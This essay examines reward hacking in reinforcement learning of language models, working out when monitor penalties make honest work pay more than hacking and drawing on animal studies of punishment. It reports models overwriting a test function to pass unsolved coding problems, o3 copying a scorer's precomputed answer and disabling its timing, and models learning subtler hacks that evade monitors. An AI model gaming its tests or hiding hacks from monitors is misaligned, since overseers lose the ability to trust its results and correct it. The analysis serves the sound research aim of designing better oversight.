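# How much reward hacking still pays when it is only partly detected and penalised

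## Reward hacking, imperfect monitors and concurrent schedules

Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a scorer assigns a number to each of a model's outputs and training makes highly scored behaviour more common. Scorers are rarely perfect, so developers sometimes add a monitor, a second system that looks for hacks and triggers a deduction from their reward. Monitors miss some hacks, which then receive their full reward. Hacking is therefore still partly rewarded, and whether a model stops doing it depends on how much reward remains and how much the model gets for honest work. Psychologists have long studied animals in a similar position, choosing between two rewarded responses when one is also punished.

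### An answer that replaces its own test

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from LeetCode, a site of practice exercises. One problem asks for the median of two sorted lists, and the prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If an answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one. A model can therefore write a median function that gives wrong results, add a run_tests() that checks nothing, and pass. Passing adds 3.0 to the reward and code that compiles adds 0.5, so the hack receives 3.5, the same as a correct solution.

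Before training, the model solved about 20 per cent of these problems. This is its honest success rate (s), the share of honest attempts that earn the task reward. An honest attempt is any attempt that uses no exploit, even if the answer is wrong. The hack works just as well on problems the model cannot solve. Wong and colleagues ran the training ten times without a monitor and without prompting or priming the model to cheat. In all ten runs, hacks came to outnumber correct answers.

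A model can learn a hack even when the hack earns less reward than doing the task correctly. In a second environment, the same researchers had the model answer patients' medical questions, with a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. The model still learned to agree with the patient.

Large commercial models do similar things. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. When asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, o3 searched the running program for the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned that, and disabled the step that would have let the scorer time it properly. METR found hacks in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one suite of tasks, and in every run on one task from another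 suite, where the model could read the whole scoring function. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast routine followed the user's intention, it answered no every time, so ignorance of that intention does not explain this behaviour well.

### How training favours whatever scores well

Wong and colleagues trained with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) break a round of GRPO into four steps in *Rate or Fate?*. First, the model writes several answers to one prompt. Second, the scorer gives each answer a reward. Third, the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Fourth, it adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage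 less probable.

If three answers in a group of 16, the size in the coding experiment, are hacks, one solves the problem honestly and twelve fail but compile, then four answers get a reward of 3.5 and twelve get 0.5. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation 1.30, so the honest success and the three hacks all get the same advantage, +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. The method also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the advantage of the whole answer, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes, so the lines that overwrite the test are reinforced as much as any others.

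The honest success did as well as any hack, but honest attempts as a class did badly. Thirteen answers were honest and only one of them paid, which puts their average advantage at −0.40 against +1.73 for hacks. Rad and colleagues compare the result to natural selection, and their analysis of GRPO has the same skeleton as the replicator equation from evolutionary theory:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of type i, fᵢ is how well that type does on average, and f̄ is the average over all types. A type's share grows when it does better than average.

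In this equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so the model must produce a hack by chance before training can amplify it. *RePO* (2025) points out that GRPO gets almost no direction from a group whose answers all earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. So once all sixteen answers hack successfully, nothing in the rewards would bring honest attempts back.

### What a monitor catches, and what happens then

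Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor. One was a larger language model that read each answer and rated how much it looked like a hack. The other was a probe, a small classifier that takes the trained model's internal activations as its input. They measured a probe on coding answers whose status they already knew, and it flagged 51 per cent of the hacks and 9.6 per cent of the other answers. Rounded, and with 100 of each kind, the counts come out like this:

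| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Honest attempts | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall (t) is the share of inspected hacks that the monitor flags, here 0.51. The false-positive rate (u) is the share of inspected honest attempts that it flags, here about 0.10. Youden's index (J) is recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.41. A perfect monitor has J = 1. At J = 0 the monitor flags hacks and honest attempts equally often, so its flags carry no information, and below zero it flags honest attempts more often. Rad and colleagues also apply the index to the scorer, comparing how often it rewards good answers and bad ones, but from here on J refers to the monitor.

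These rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold for a flag. With a strict threshold, the same probe caught 13 of every 100 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1 of every 100 honest attempts. With a loose one, it caught 88 and wrongly flagged 40. The loose threshold has the highest J of the three, 0.48, but using it would mean penalising those 40 honest attempts. The rates also depend on the data, since Wong and colleagues set the middle threshold to give 5 per cent false positives on the probe's own validation data, but it gave nearly twice that on coding answers.

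A developer may also inspect only some episodes (an episode is one complete attempt by the model). Coverage (c) is the share of episodes the monitor inspects. The detection probability (d) is the chance that a given hack gets flagged, and it equals coverage times recall. If this probe inspected half of all episodes, d would be 0.5 × 0.51, so it would flag about one hack in four.

Equal numbers of hacks and honest attempts make a table easy to read, but hacks may be rare early in training. At METR's figure of 0.7 per cent, a thousand runs would contain seven hacks. A monitor as good as this probe would flag about four of these and about 95 honest runs. METR reported very high false-positive rates for its own detection methods and had people read the flagged runs. Such human review is hardly possible in training, because each of the coding runs produced 256 answers per step for 400 steps, or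 over 100,000 in all.

Training procedures usually respond to a flag with a penalty (P), an amount subtracted from the episode's reward. Wong and colleagues normally set it at 3.0, which leaves a flagged hack with 0.5, no better than a failed honest attempt. A variant in *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting hacks in code, subtracts an amount proportional to the monitor's score, so more suspicious episodes lose more reward. The alternative is screening, which drops flagged episodes from training without penalising them.

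Suppose the monitor flags two of the three hacks in the group of sixteen. A penalty of 3.0 gives the flagged hacks an advantage of −0.38, so training makes them less likely. Screening removes them from the calculation, so training makes them neither more nor less likely. In both cases the undetected hack's advantage rises, from +1.73 to +2.65 under the penalty and to +2.45 under screening, because fewer answers in its group now earn the full reward. The one honest success gets the same increase.

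### Reinforcers, punishers and schedules

In the psychology of learning, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely in future, and a punisher is one that makes it less likely. Both are defined only by this effect, regardless of pain or intent. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a paper on behavioural therapy, gives the example of a driver who takes up two parking spaces and hears a passer-by call it inconsiderate. If the driver parks that way less often afterwards, the remark was probably a punisher.

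Extinction also reduces behaviour, but it does so because the response stops producing its reward. Under punishment, the response still produces the reward but also brings something aversive, such as a footshock. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes this difference in animals working for food or drugs.

A schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) defines the two basic types. On a ratio schedule, reward depends only on responding. In the random version, each response has a fixed chance of earning a reward, so a rat on the paper's "RR-20" schedule earned a food pellet for one lever press in twenty on average. On an interval schedule, reward also depends on time. A reward becomes available after some period and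 stays available until the next response collects it.

A concurrent schedule makes two or more responses available at once, each with its own rule for reward, and here the two families pull behaviour in different directions. Suppose a pigeon can peck either of two keys, on interval schedules that average 20 seconds and 60 seconds. Cleaveland (2024), in *The active time model of concurrent choice*, gives the chance that a peck pays as 1 − e^(−t/λ), where t is the time since the bird last chose that key and λ is the key's average interval. A bird that pecks only the richer key, once every six seconds, has a 26 per cent chance of food each time. Meanwhile the chance on the neglected key climbs, and after 18 seconds it too has reached 26 per cent. From then on a switch pays better, so a sensible bird divides its pecks. (The matching law describes how animals divide them.)

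Ratio schedules give no such reason to switch, because a key doesn't become more likely to deliver a reward while it is neglected. Choosing the better of two unequal ratio schedules every time yields the most reward. In *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules*, Herrnstein and Loveland (1975) found that pigeons usually, but not always, come close to this.

### The correspondence, and where it is loose

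Reinforcement learning with a fixed scorer and a fixed monitor resembles a pair of ratio schedules, since the chance that the next hack goes undetected does not rise with the time since the model last hacked. Results from animals on interval schedules, where it is worth dividing responses between the options to some extent whatever the punishment, therefore need adjusting before they can be usefully applied to a training run.

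| Animal experiment | Training run |
|---|---|
| Two responses available at once | A hack and an honest attempt at the same prompt |
| Reinforcer, such as food | The reward for passing the scorer (R) |
| Chance that the unpunished response pays | Honest success rate (s) |
| Paid response on the punished key | A hack that the monitor misses |
| Punisher, such as a shock | A flag, with its penalty (P) |
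| Chance of a shock on the punished key | Detection probability (d) |
| Shock delivered on the wrong key | A flag on an honest attempt |
| Extinction | Repairing the scorer so that the exploit no longer pays |

METR suggests that a more robust remedy is to use the monitor to find an exploit, then patch the scoring function without punishing the model. Screening has no close counterpart in animal experiments, because an experimenter cannot erase a peck from the pigeon's experience.

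The analogy with concurrent schedules is weakest in what counts as a response. A pigeon has one key, and the switch behind it registers every peck alike, but a model can overwrite run_tests() in many ways. Wong and colleagues saw functions that returned at once, functions that checked only a few hard-coded cases, false tests written to match a wrong solution, and tests that printed values without comparing them to anything. Each variant has its own chance of being flagged, so d is an average over the current mix, and training can change that mix and may add variants that the monitor misses. When the larger language model served as monitor, 29 per cent of hacks were followed by a block of explanation, against 5 per cent in unmonitored runs, and the monitor made slightly more mistakes when such explanations were present.

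Penalties also differ from shocks because an animal receives food and a shock as two separate events, whereas the training procedure adds reward and penalty into one number before it updates the model. When P equals R, that number is zero for a flagged hack, so the hack is more like an unrewarded response than a painful one. A flag counts as a punisher only if it reduces hacking, which has to be tested. In the coding environment, most runs with a straightforward penalty still ended in hacking.

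### Three possible results

A model may keep hacking openly, even as the monitor keeps flagging and penalising it, because hacking still earns more reward than the alternative. Wong and colleagues saw this with small penalties and low-recall monitors. The model took up the hack despite occasional deductions, without first learning to evade the monitor.

A penalty may displace hacking, meaning that hacking falls and honest attempts take its place, as measured independently of the monitor. In the *hacktrace* experiments, a heavier penalty kept up over long training brought cheating to 0.0 per cent with 21.3 per cent honest passes, while a penalty based on a rival monitor left cheating at 50.9 per cent. Under the heaviest proportional penalties that Wong and colleagues tried, 40 per cent of runs degenerated into answers that were almost all wrong. A fall in hacking of that kind is not displacement,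 because honest work does not replace the hacking.

Hacking may instead be concealed, continuing in forms the monitor misses while flagged hacking falls. METR warned in 2025 that penalising caught hacks would reward subtler ones. In three of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the accuracy of the language-model monitor fell by 43 per cent during training. The number of flags falls under both concealment and displacement, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Wong and colleagues could distinguish them because they could still run the real tests.

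## The break-even point between hacking and honest work

The break-even point is where a hack and an honest attempt earn the same average reward after penalties. It depends on the sizes of the reward and the penalty, the honest success rate, and the monitor's quality and coverage.

### What each choice pays on average

Suppose a hack always passes the scorer and so earns the reward R. The monitor flags it with probability ct, and a flag subtracts the penalty P but leaves the reward in place. The average payoff of a hack, its residual payoff, is then

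R − ctP

An honest attempt earns R only when it succeeds, which happens with frequency s. The monitor wrongly flags it with probability cu, and the penalty applies whether or not the attempt succeeded. Its average payoff is

sR − cuP

Honest work pays more when sR − cuP is greater than R − ctP. Collecting the penalties on one side and the rewards on the other gives c(t − u)P > (1 − s)R, and because t − u is Youden's index J, this becomes

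cJP > (1 − s)R

The right-hand side is hacking's advantage without monitoring, which is the reward it earns on problems the model would otherwise fail. The left-hand side is how much more a hack loses to penalties, on average, than an honest attempt does. Any reward that both receive, such as the 0.5 for code that compiles in the coding environment, cancels out.

Dividing by JP gives the coverage that honest work needs:

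c > (1 − s)R / (JP)

If the result is above 1, no level of coverage is enough, because a monitor can't inspect more than 100% of episodes. The developer then has to raise the penalty, improve the monitor or make the tasks more solvable. If J is zero or negative, a larger penalty doesn't help either, since it lowers the expected reward for honest attempts at least as much as for hacks.

A false positive does as much harm in this formula as a missed hack. Flagging ten more of every hundred honest attempts lowers J by 0.1, and so does missing ten more of every hundred hacks. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) report a similar result in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by offending.

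Hacks don't always earn the full reward. *hacktrace* gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a failing test, but then another test fails. If H is the average reward of a hack before penalties, the condition becomes cJP > H − sR.

This version helps explain why the model in Wong and colleagues' medical environment learned to agree with patients' mistaken guesses, although agreement earned 0.5 and a correct answer earned 1.0. The model began with a success rate of about 25 per cent on those questions, so when the patient's guess was wrong, an honest attempt was worth about 0.25 on average, while agreement reliably earned 0.5. With a penalty of 1.0, a monitor that inspected everything would need a J above 0.25 to make the honest attempt worth more. The first probe for this environment had a recall of 0.18 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, so its J was only 0.08, and penalising the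 answers it flagged did not reduce the hacking.

### When a flag also cancels the reward

Some penalty schemes take away the reward as well as subtracting P. A hack then earns R when the monitor misses it and −P when the monitor flags it. With detection probability d, its average payoff is

(1 − d)R − dP = R − d(R + P)

If the monitor never flags honest attempts, these still pay sR, and honest work pays more when

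d > (1 − s)R / (R + P)

The table compares the detection probability needed under both schemes, for R = 1, s = 0.2 and no false positives.

| Penalty P | Flag subtracts P only | Flag cancels R and subtracts P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None suffices | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

For a hack that passes, cancelling the reward has the same effect as adding R to the penalty. This matters a great deal when the penalty is small but hardly at all when it is nine times the reward. A penalty of 1, for example, needs twice the detection probability to deter hacking if the reward is not cancelled.

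False positives also weigh a little less when a flag cancels the reward, because a failed honest attempt has no reward to lose. If flags fall equally often on successful and failed attempts, the full condition is

c[t(R + P) − u(sR + P)] > (1 − s)R

At its middle threshold, Wong and colleagues' coding probe flags 51 per cent of hacks (t = 0.51) and 9.6 per cent of honest episodes (u = 0.096). Suppose the penalty equals the reward (P = R) and honest work succeeds 20 per cent of the time (s = 0.2). If a flag also cancelled the reward, the probe would have to inspect 88 per cent of episodes to bring the expected return from hacking down to that from honest work. If a flag only subtracted P, inspecting every episode would not be enough.

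Screening has no comparable threshold, because the hacks left in training still receive a reward of R, while the remaining honest attempts still average sR. Better detection leaves fewer hacks to learn from, but any that remain still receive more reward than the average honest attempt.

### A monitor that is right nine times in ten

The coding environment suits this calculation because a hack and a correct solution earned the same reward, and Wong and colleagues added no length penalty or other incentive that would favour the hack. An honest solution that failed even one test got none of the 3.0 reward for passing. The standard penalty of 3.0 did not remove the reward.

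To study accuracy separately from evasion, the researchers built artificial monitors. They took the true label of each answer, hack or not, and flipped a random share of the labels. Flipping 10 per cent gives a monitor with t = 0.9, u = 0.1 and J = 0.8. The researchers put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. They used a solve rate of 35 per cent, roughly the average when hacking broke out in their runs. The two totals break down as follows:

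| | Hack | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing | 3.00 | 0.35 × 3.00 = 1.05 |
| Reward for code that compiles | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average penalty | −0.9 × 3.00 = −2.70 | −0.1 × 3.00 = −0.30 |
| Average total | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Wong and colleagues say the penalty for honest work falls on 10 per cent of correct attempts, but the total comes to their figure of 1.25 only if it falls on 10 per cent of all honest attempts, including failures. If only correct attempts could be penalised, the total would be about 1.45. Random flips affect failures too, so 1.25 is the better figure.

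By the same arithmetic, hacking would instead earn more than honest work if the monitor were 70 per cent accurate. A hack would earn 3.5 − 2.1 = 1.4, and an honest attempt would earn 1.55 − 0.9 = 0.65. When P equals R and the monitor inspects everything, J must exceed 1 − s, which is 0.65 here, for honest work to earn more. A monitor made by flipping labels has a J of twice its accuracy minus one, so its accuracy must exceed 82.5 per cent.

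At the start of training, when s was 0.20, hacks and honest attempts would both earn 0.8 under the 90 per cent monitor. Honest work's entire 0.45 advantage in the researchers' example comes from the rise in s to 0.35 before hacking took off. If hacking had taken off sooner, honest work would have had little or no advantage under the same monitor.

Wong and colleagues report that the performance of models trained against these artificial monitors matched the expected payoffs. But a better average payoff doesn't guarantee the outcome of every run. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a blog post on an earlier version of the environment, the same three researchers did three training runs with the 90 per cent monitor and a penalty equal to the reward for correctness. Hacks came to outnumber correct answers in one run, and the trained models hacked 15 per cent of the time on average across all three.

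The blog post also describes a probe that left no hacking at all, although its accuracy during training was only 80 per cent, below the break-even 82.5 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict the formula, because the runs with this probe contained at most three hacks each among tens of thousands of answers. Accuracy in such a run depends almost entirely on the honest attempts, so 80 per cent means a false-positive rate of about 0.2 and reveals almost nothing about recall. If the probe would have caught nearly every hack, its J was also close to 0.8, the same as for the 90 per cent monitor. The researchers suggest that the probe may have picked up precursors of hacking. Three runs of each are too few to tell whether the probe was better than the 90 per cent monitor.

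### How much coverage is enough

The next table gives the coverage needed when J = 0.8 and a flag subtracts P without removing the reward. The success rates of 0.20 and 0.49 are Wong and colleagues' starting figures for their standard problems and an easier set, and 0.35 comes from their worked example.

| Honest success rate (s) | P = 0.5R | P = R | P = 2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.00 (impossible) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
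| 0.35 | 1.63 (impossible) | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 0.49 | 1.28 (impossible) | 0.64 | 0.32 |

With a penalty of half the reward, no amount of coverage makes honest work the better choice in any of the three cases. Even a perfect monitor that inspected every episode would leave each hack with half of R, which is more than the 0.49R that an honest attempt earns on average when it succeeds 49 per cent of the time. In general, no monitor can make honest work the better choice if the penalty is smaller than (1 − s)R.

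The starting success rates may be too generous. Wong and colleagues call them average pass@16, which usually means the share of problems a model solves at least once in sixteen tries. If so, the success rate of a single attempt would be lower. Elsewhere they put half of the untrained model's success rate at about 6 per cent, so the full rate would be near 12 per cent. At s = 0.12, a monitor with J = 0.8 and a penalty equal to the reward would need a coverage of 1.10, which is above the maximum of 1, so honest work could not earn as much reward as hacking until the model had improved.

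Actual monitors often have a J well below 0.8. The table below covers Wong and colleagues' coding probe at its three thresholds, and two large language models used as judges, Qwen3 235B and Kimi K2.5. The last two columns come from the formula for the smallest penalty that works at full coverage, (1 − s)/J times the reward.

| Monitor | t | u | J | P/R needed at s = 0.20 | P/R needed at s = 0.35 |
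|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 6.56 | 5.33 |
| Probe, middle threshold | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The researchers usually used either the probe at its middle threshold or the Qwen3 235B judge as the monitor, with a penalty equal to the reward. Neither monitor reaches break-even at either success rate, though the judge comes very close at 0.35. With the probe and a success rate of 0.35, a hack would earn 1.97 and an honest attempt 1.26. Most of these runs ended in hacking. The payoffs alone could explain that, although the models also learned to evade both monitors.

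### Certainty and severity

Coverage and penalty appear in the break-even condition only as a product, so a developer can reduce one and raise the other. With J = 0.8 and s = 0.35, honest work breaks even at a penalty of 0.81R if the monitor inspects every episode, and at 8.1R if it inspects a tenth of them. The average penalty from false positives is the same in both cases, because it depends on the same product. Rare inspections with severe penalties therefore look attractive, since inspections cost money and raising the penalty doesn't.

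The economist Gary Becker analysed this trade-off for crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. He wrote that expected utility as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment, Y the income from the offence and U the utility of a given income. If utility rises in proportion to income, the offender is neutral towards risk, and the expression reduces to Y − pf. This has the same form as the residual payoff of a hack, R − dP. An increase of 10 per cent in the probability then deters as much as an increase of 10 per cent in the punishment.

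Catching and convicting people is expensive, so if offenders were risk-neutral, society would minimise its losses by making the probability of conviction, p, almost zero and the punishment, f, correspondingly high. Becker thought this saving helped to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

The result depends on offenders' attitude to risk. Severity deters risk-averse people more than certainty does, which strengthens the case for rare, harsh punishment, while certainty deters risk-seeking people more. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, and he inferred that offenders were risk-seeking within the range the data covered. For such offenders, a moderate probability of conviction and a moderate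 punishment generally minimise the loss.

Raising the penalty makes up for narrow coverage better than it makes up for a poor monitor. If a monitor has a low J because it flags many honest attempts, a penalty large enough to deter hacking also cancels the reward for honest work. At the loose threshold and s = 0.35, deterring hacking with the probe requires a penalty of 1.35R. False positives would then reduce the average payoff of an honest attempt by 0.53R, more than the 0.35R it earns, so both hacking and honest work would have a negative average payoff.

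An answer that attempts nothing and escapes the monitor would then beat both. Wong and colleagues saw such answers under heavy proportional penalties, including a function that returned its input and earned 0.45. Honest work must therefore also satisfy sR > cuP to earn more than doing nothing.

### What the formula assumes

The break-even condition assumes that the learner follows average payoff, that there is one kind of hack, and that its detection probability stays fixed.

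Training with GRPO follows average payoff only roughly, because the method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. A very large penalty raises that standard deviation, which partly offsets the penalty. In a group of sixteen answers, no advantage can fall below −3.87, the negative square root of fifteen, however large the penalty is. If the monitor flags one hack in the earlier example of three hacks, one honest success and twelve failures, a penalty of 6 gives that hack an advantage of −2.32, and a penalty of 30 gives it −3.82.

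This makes harsher penalties a weaker substitute for coverage. Suppose one monitor flags one hack in every such group with a penalty of 6, and another flags one hack in every fifth group with a penalty of 30. Both average a penalty of 2 per hack. The advantages of the three hacks add up to +1.29 per group under the frequent penalty, but to an average of +3.64 under the rare one, because four groups in five contain no flag and fully reinforce all three hacks. By this arithmetic, the normalisation in GRPO acts like a preference for risk in Becker's model, since the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity.

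The assumption of a single kind of hack leaves out a mixed strategy, in which the model tries to solve the problem and also overwrites the tests in case it fails. Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if it overwrites the tests and fails the real ones, so a monitor based on their labels flags a correct mixed answer only by mistake. With their 90 per cent monitor, the mixed strategy would earn a reward of 3.2 in the 35 per cent of cases where the solution is right and 0.8 in the rest. The average is 1.64, more than for either plain hacking or honest work.

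Honest work beats this strategy only when cJP > R. This condition no longer depends on the success rate, so making the tasks easier no longer helps. With J = 0.8 and full coverage (c = 1), the penalty P must be more than 1.25 times the reward R.

Models sometimes give a correct solution and still attempt a hack. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained without a monitor hacked about 79 per cent of the time in evaluation, and in another 14 per cent of cases they solved the problem correctly but still defined their own test function. Wong and colleagues later used the real labels to screen out every true hack, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. In one example run, most of the answers that passed the screening had tried to overwrite the tests.

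A monitor can close this gap by flagging the exploit itself, whether or not the solution is correct. *hacktrace* trains its monitor on labels that mark an attempted shortcut even when it fails or when the code also passes the hidden tests. A mixed answer would then be as likely to be detected as a plain hack, and the original condition would apply again.

Hacks can also differ in how much they earn and how easily a monitor detects them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) represents each strategy by its reward and its detection probability, and defines a "detection frontier" as the lowest detection probability at which a given reward can be earned. Under the model's assumptions, a larger reward brings a higher detection probability, and each extra unit of reward raises that probability by at least as much as the one before. Honest work then has to be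 worth more than hacking at every point on the frontier, so a calculation for the most common hack may miss a smaller, safer one that is still worth more than honest work.

The detection probability may also fall during training, and a modest fall can make hacking more rewarding than honest work. In the worked example, honest work earns 0.45 more than hacking when the monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks. If the monitor catches only 75 per cent and the false-positive rate stays at 10 per cent, that advantage disappears. At 70 per cent, hacking earns 1.4, while an honest attempt still earns 1.25.

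## Punishing one of two rewarded responses in animals and people

The break-even condition puts rewards and penalties on one scale and assumes that the learner responds to their sum. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption on pigeons, rats and people by rewarding two responses and then adding shocks or fines to one or both. Most of these experiments used interval schedules, which resemble a training run less closely than ratio schedules do.

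### The matching law

Richard Herrnstein published the basic finding about unpunished choice in 1961. He gave three pigeons two keys to peck, each paying grain on its own interval schedule, and tried four pairs of schedules, as Klapes (2020), in *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, recounts. In one pair, grain became available about every 2.25 minutes on one key and every 4.5 minutes on the other. Each key's share of the pecks came close to its share of the grain deliveries. If B stands for the number of responses on each key and r for the number of rewards the bird collects there, the matching law is

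B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

A pigeon that collects 40 rewards an hour from one key and 20 from the other should make two-thirds of its pecks on the first key.

Animals usually choose a little less sharply than this. The generalised matching law, which psychologists commonly credit to a 1974 paper by William Baum, allows for this with two adjustable numbers:

B₁ / B₂ = b (r₁ / r₂)^a

The coefficient b measures a bias towards one side that is unrelated to how often it delivers food, such as a preference for its type of grain. The exponent a measures sensitivity to the reward ratio. When a and b are both 1, the equation reduces to Herrnstein's law. With a = 0.8 and no bias, a reward ratio of 2 gives a response ratio of 1.74, so the richer key gets 0.64 of the pecks instead of 0.67. Psychologists call this undermatching. In overmatching, which is rarer, the richer key's share of the pecks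 exceeds its share of the rewards.

### Why fixed chances favour one response

The matching law refers to the number of rewards an animal collects. On an interval schedule, that number depends mostly on how much time has passed, but on a ratio schedule it depends on how often the animal chooses each key, so the two schedules lead to very different outcomes.

Suppose each peck has a 0.2 chance of reward on one key and a 0.1 chance on the other. A bird that divides its pecks equally gets two-thirds of its rewards from the better key, so to match its pecks to its rewards it must make two-thirds of its pecks there. It then gets four-fifths of its rewards from that key and has to shift further. The shifting stops only when every peck goes to the better key. Matching and maximising therefore both predict exclusive choice of the better key on ratio schedules, and the near-exclusive choices that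 Herrnstein and Loveland saw in their pigeons are consistent with either.

Hacks are also rewarded with a fixed probability, so a learner that divided its choices in proportion to the returns from each option would gradually shift towards all hacks or all honest attempts, even if their average returns differed only slightly.

Real animals don't always choose the better option as often as would earn them the most. In *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* (Kubanek and Snyder, 2015), two monkeys chose between two targets that gave drops of water of different average sizes. Neither target became more valuable while a monkey neglected it, so choosing the richer one more often than matching requires would have earned more water. When its drops were three times as large on average, the monkeys chose it in 73.5 and 71.9 per cent of trials, close to the 75 per cent that matching gives. Kubanek and Snyder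 suggest that noise in the brain's comparison of values limits how sharp the choice can be, because a sharper choice would take exponentially more neurons. The better target also changed every 7 to 17 trials, whereas a fixed scorer would keep favouring the same response. Still, the monkeys preferred the target with the larger payoff, but the payoffs were a poor guide to how strong that preference would be.

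### Two ways to add punishment

There are two main proposals for adding punishment to the matching law. In the subtractive model, which Peter de Villiers proposed in 1977, each punisher cancels a reward on the response that produced it. If p is the number of punishers on each side, the share of responses on the first side is

(r₁ − p₁) / (r₁ − p₁ + r₂ − p₂)

In the competitive model, which Deluty proposed in 1976, punishing one response makes the other more attractive, so each punisher counts as an extra reward on the opposite side:

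(r₁ + p₂) / (r₁ + p₂ + r₂ + p₁)

The table applies both equations to a richer side that gives 40 rewards an hour and a leaner side that gives 20. The last two columns show the share of responses on the richer side.

| Punishers per hour | Subtractive model | Competitive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 on each side | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 10 on the richer side, 5 on the leaner | 0.67 | 0.60 |
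| 10 on the richer side only | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Punishing both responses equally best separates the subtractive model from the additive one, because preference for the richer side should rise under the first and fall under the second. Suppose one side yields 20 rewards and the other 40, and each also yields ten punishers. Subtracting ten from each side leaves 10 and 30, which raises the richer side's share from two-thirds to three-quarters. Adding ten to each side gives 30 and 50, which lowers that share to five-eighths.

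A monitor that rarely flags honest work is closest to the last row. There, both models predict a shift away from the punished side, and their predictions differ by only 0.03. Deluty's own experiment was also poorly suited to telling the two models apart. Three rats pressed two levers that each paid food about every 90 seconds. The first lever also delivered a shock about every six minutes, while the shocks on the second ranged from none to one every three minutes. As shocks on the second lever became more frequent, the rats pressed the first one more. Deluty took this as support for the competitive model, but both models predict it. With these schedules, the first lever's share should rise from 0.44 to 0.55 under the competitive model and from 0.43 to 0.60 under the subtractive one.

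A 1978 experiment by Bradshaw and colleagues provided better evidence for competition. Four people pressed a single lever for pennies. The researchers used a one-response version of the matching law to estimate how much behaviour each person had to distribute and how much reward they got from everything other than the lever. When pressing also occasionally cost the participants a penny, the estimate of total behaviour did not change, but the estimate of reward from other sources rose in all four. Klapes points out that the competitive model implies this result.

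The difference between the models matters more when rewards come with a fixed chance. Suppose only hacks are punished, each hack earns one unit of reward and loses m units on average to penalties, and each honest attempt earns s. Under the subtractive model, a matching learner moves entirely to whichever response has the higher net return, so hacking disappears when m is greater than 1 − s. This is the break-even condition for a monitor with no false positives. Under the competitive model, the share of hacks settles instead at

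(1 − s) / (1 − s + m)

With s = 0.35 and m at its break-even value of 0.65, half of all attempts would still be hacks. Doubling the penalty would reduce that share to a third. Larger penalties would make hacking rarer still, but no finite penalty would eliminate it.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty for a single answer is subtracted from its reward by construction. If animals followed the competitive rule instead of this subtractive one, their behaviour would be a poor guide to training.

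### Tests with shocks and money

De Villiers made the first direct comparison in 1980. Three pigeons pecked one key that delivered grain every minute on average and another that delivered it every three minutes. De Villiers then added shocks at equal rates on both keys and varied their strength. Two birds increased their preference for the richer key in every shock condition, and the increase was larger with stronger shocks. The third bird's preference for that key fell in the first condition and rose in all the others.

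In that experiment, the birds collected food at rates considerably different from those scheduled. De Villiers therefore ran a second experiment with three new pigeons and a schedule that kept the rates closer to plan. One bird shifted towards the richer key in all three shock conditions, and each of the other two did so in two of the three. In both experiments, most shifts were in the direction the subtractive model predicts.

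Farley extended this work in the same year with three experiments. In the first, three pigeons worked on five pairs of food schedules, with and without shocks on each key every 30 seconds on average. The shocks again increased their preference for the richer key. In the second, six pigeons received shocks at several rates while the food schedules stayed the same. Klapes explains that total pecking should rise with punishment under the competitive model and fall under the subtractive one. All six birds pecked less in every shock condition than without shocks.

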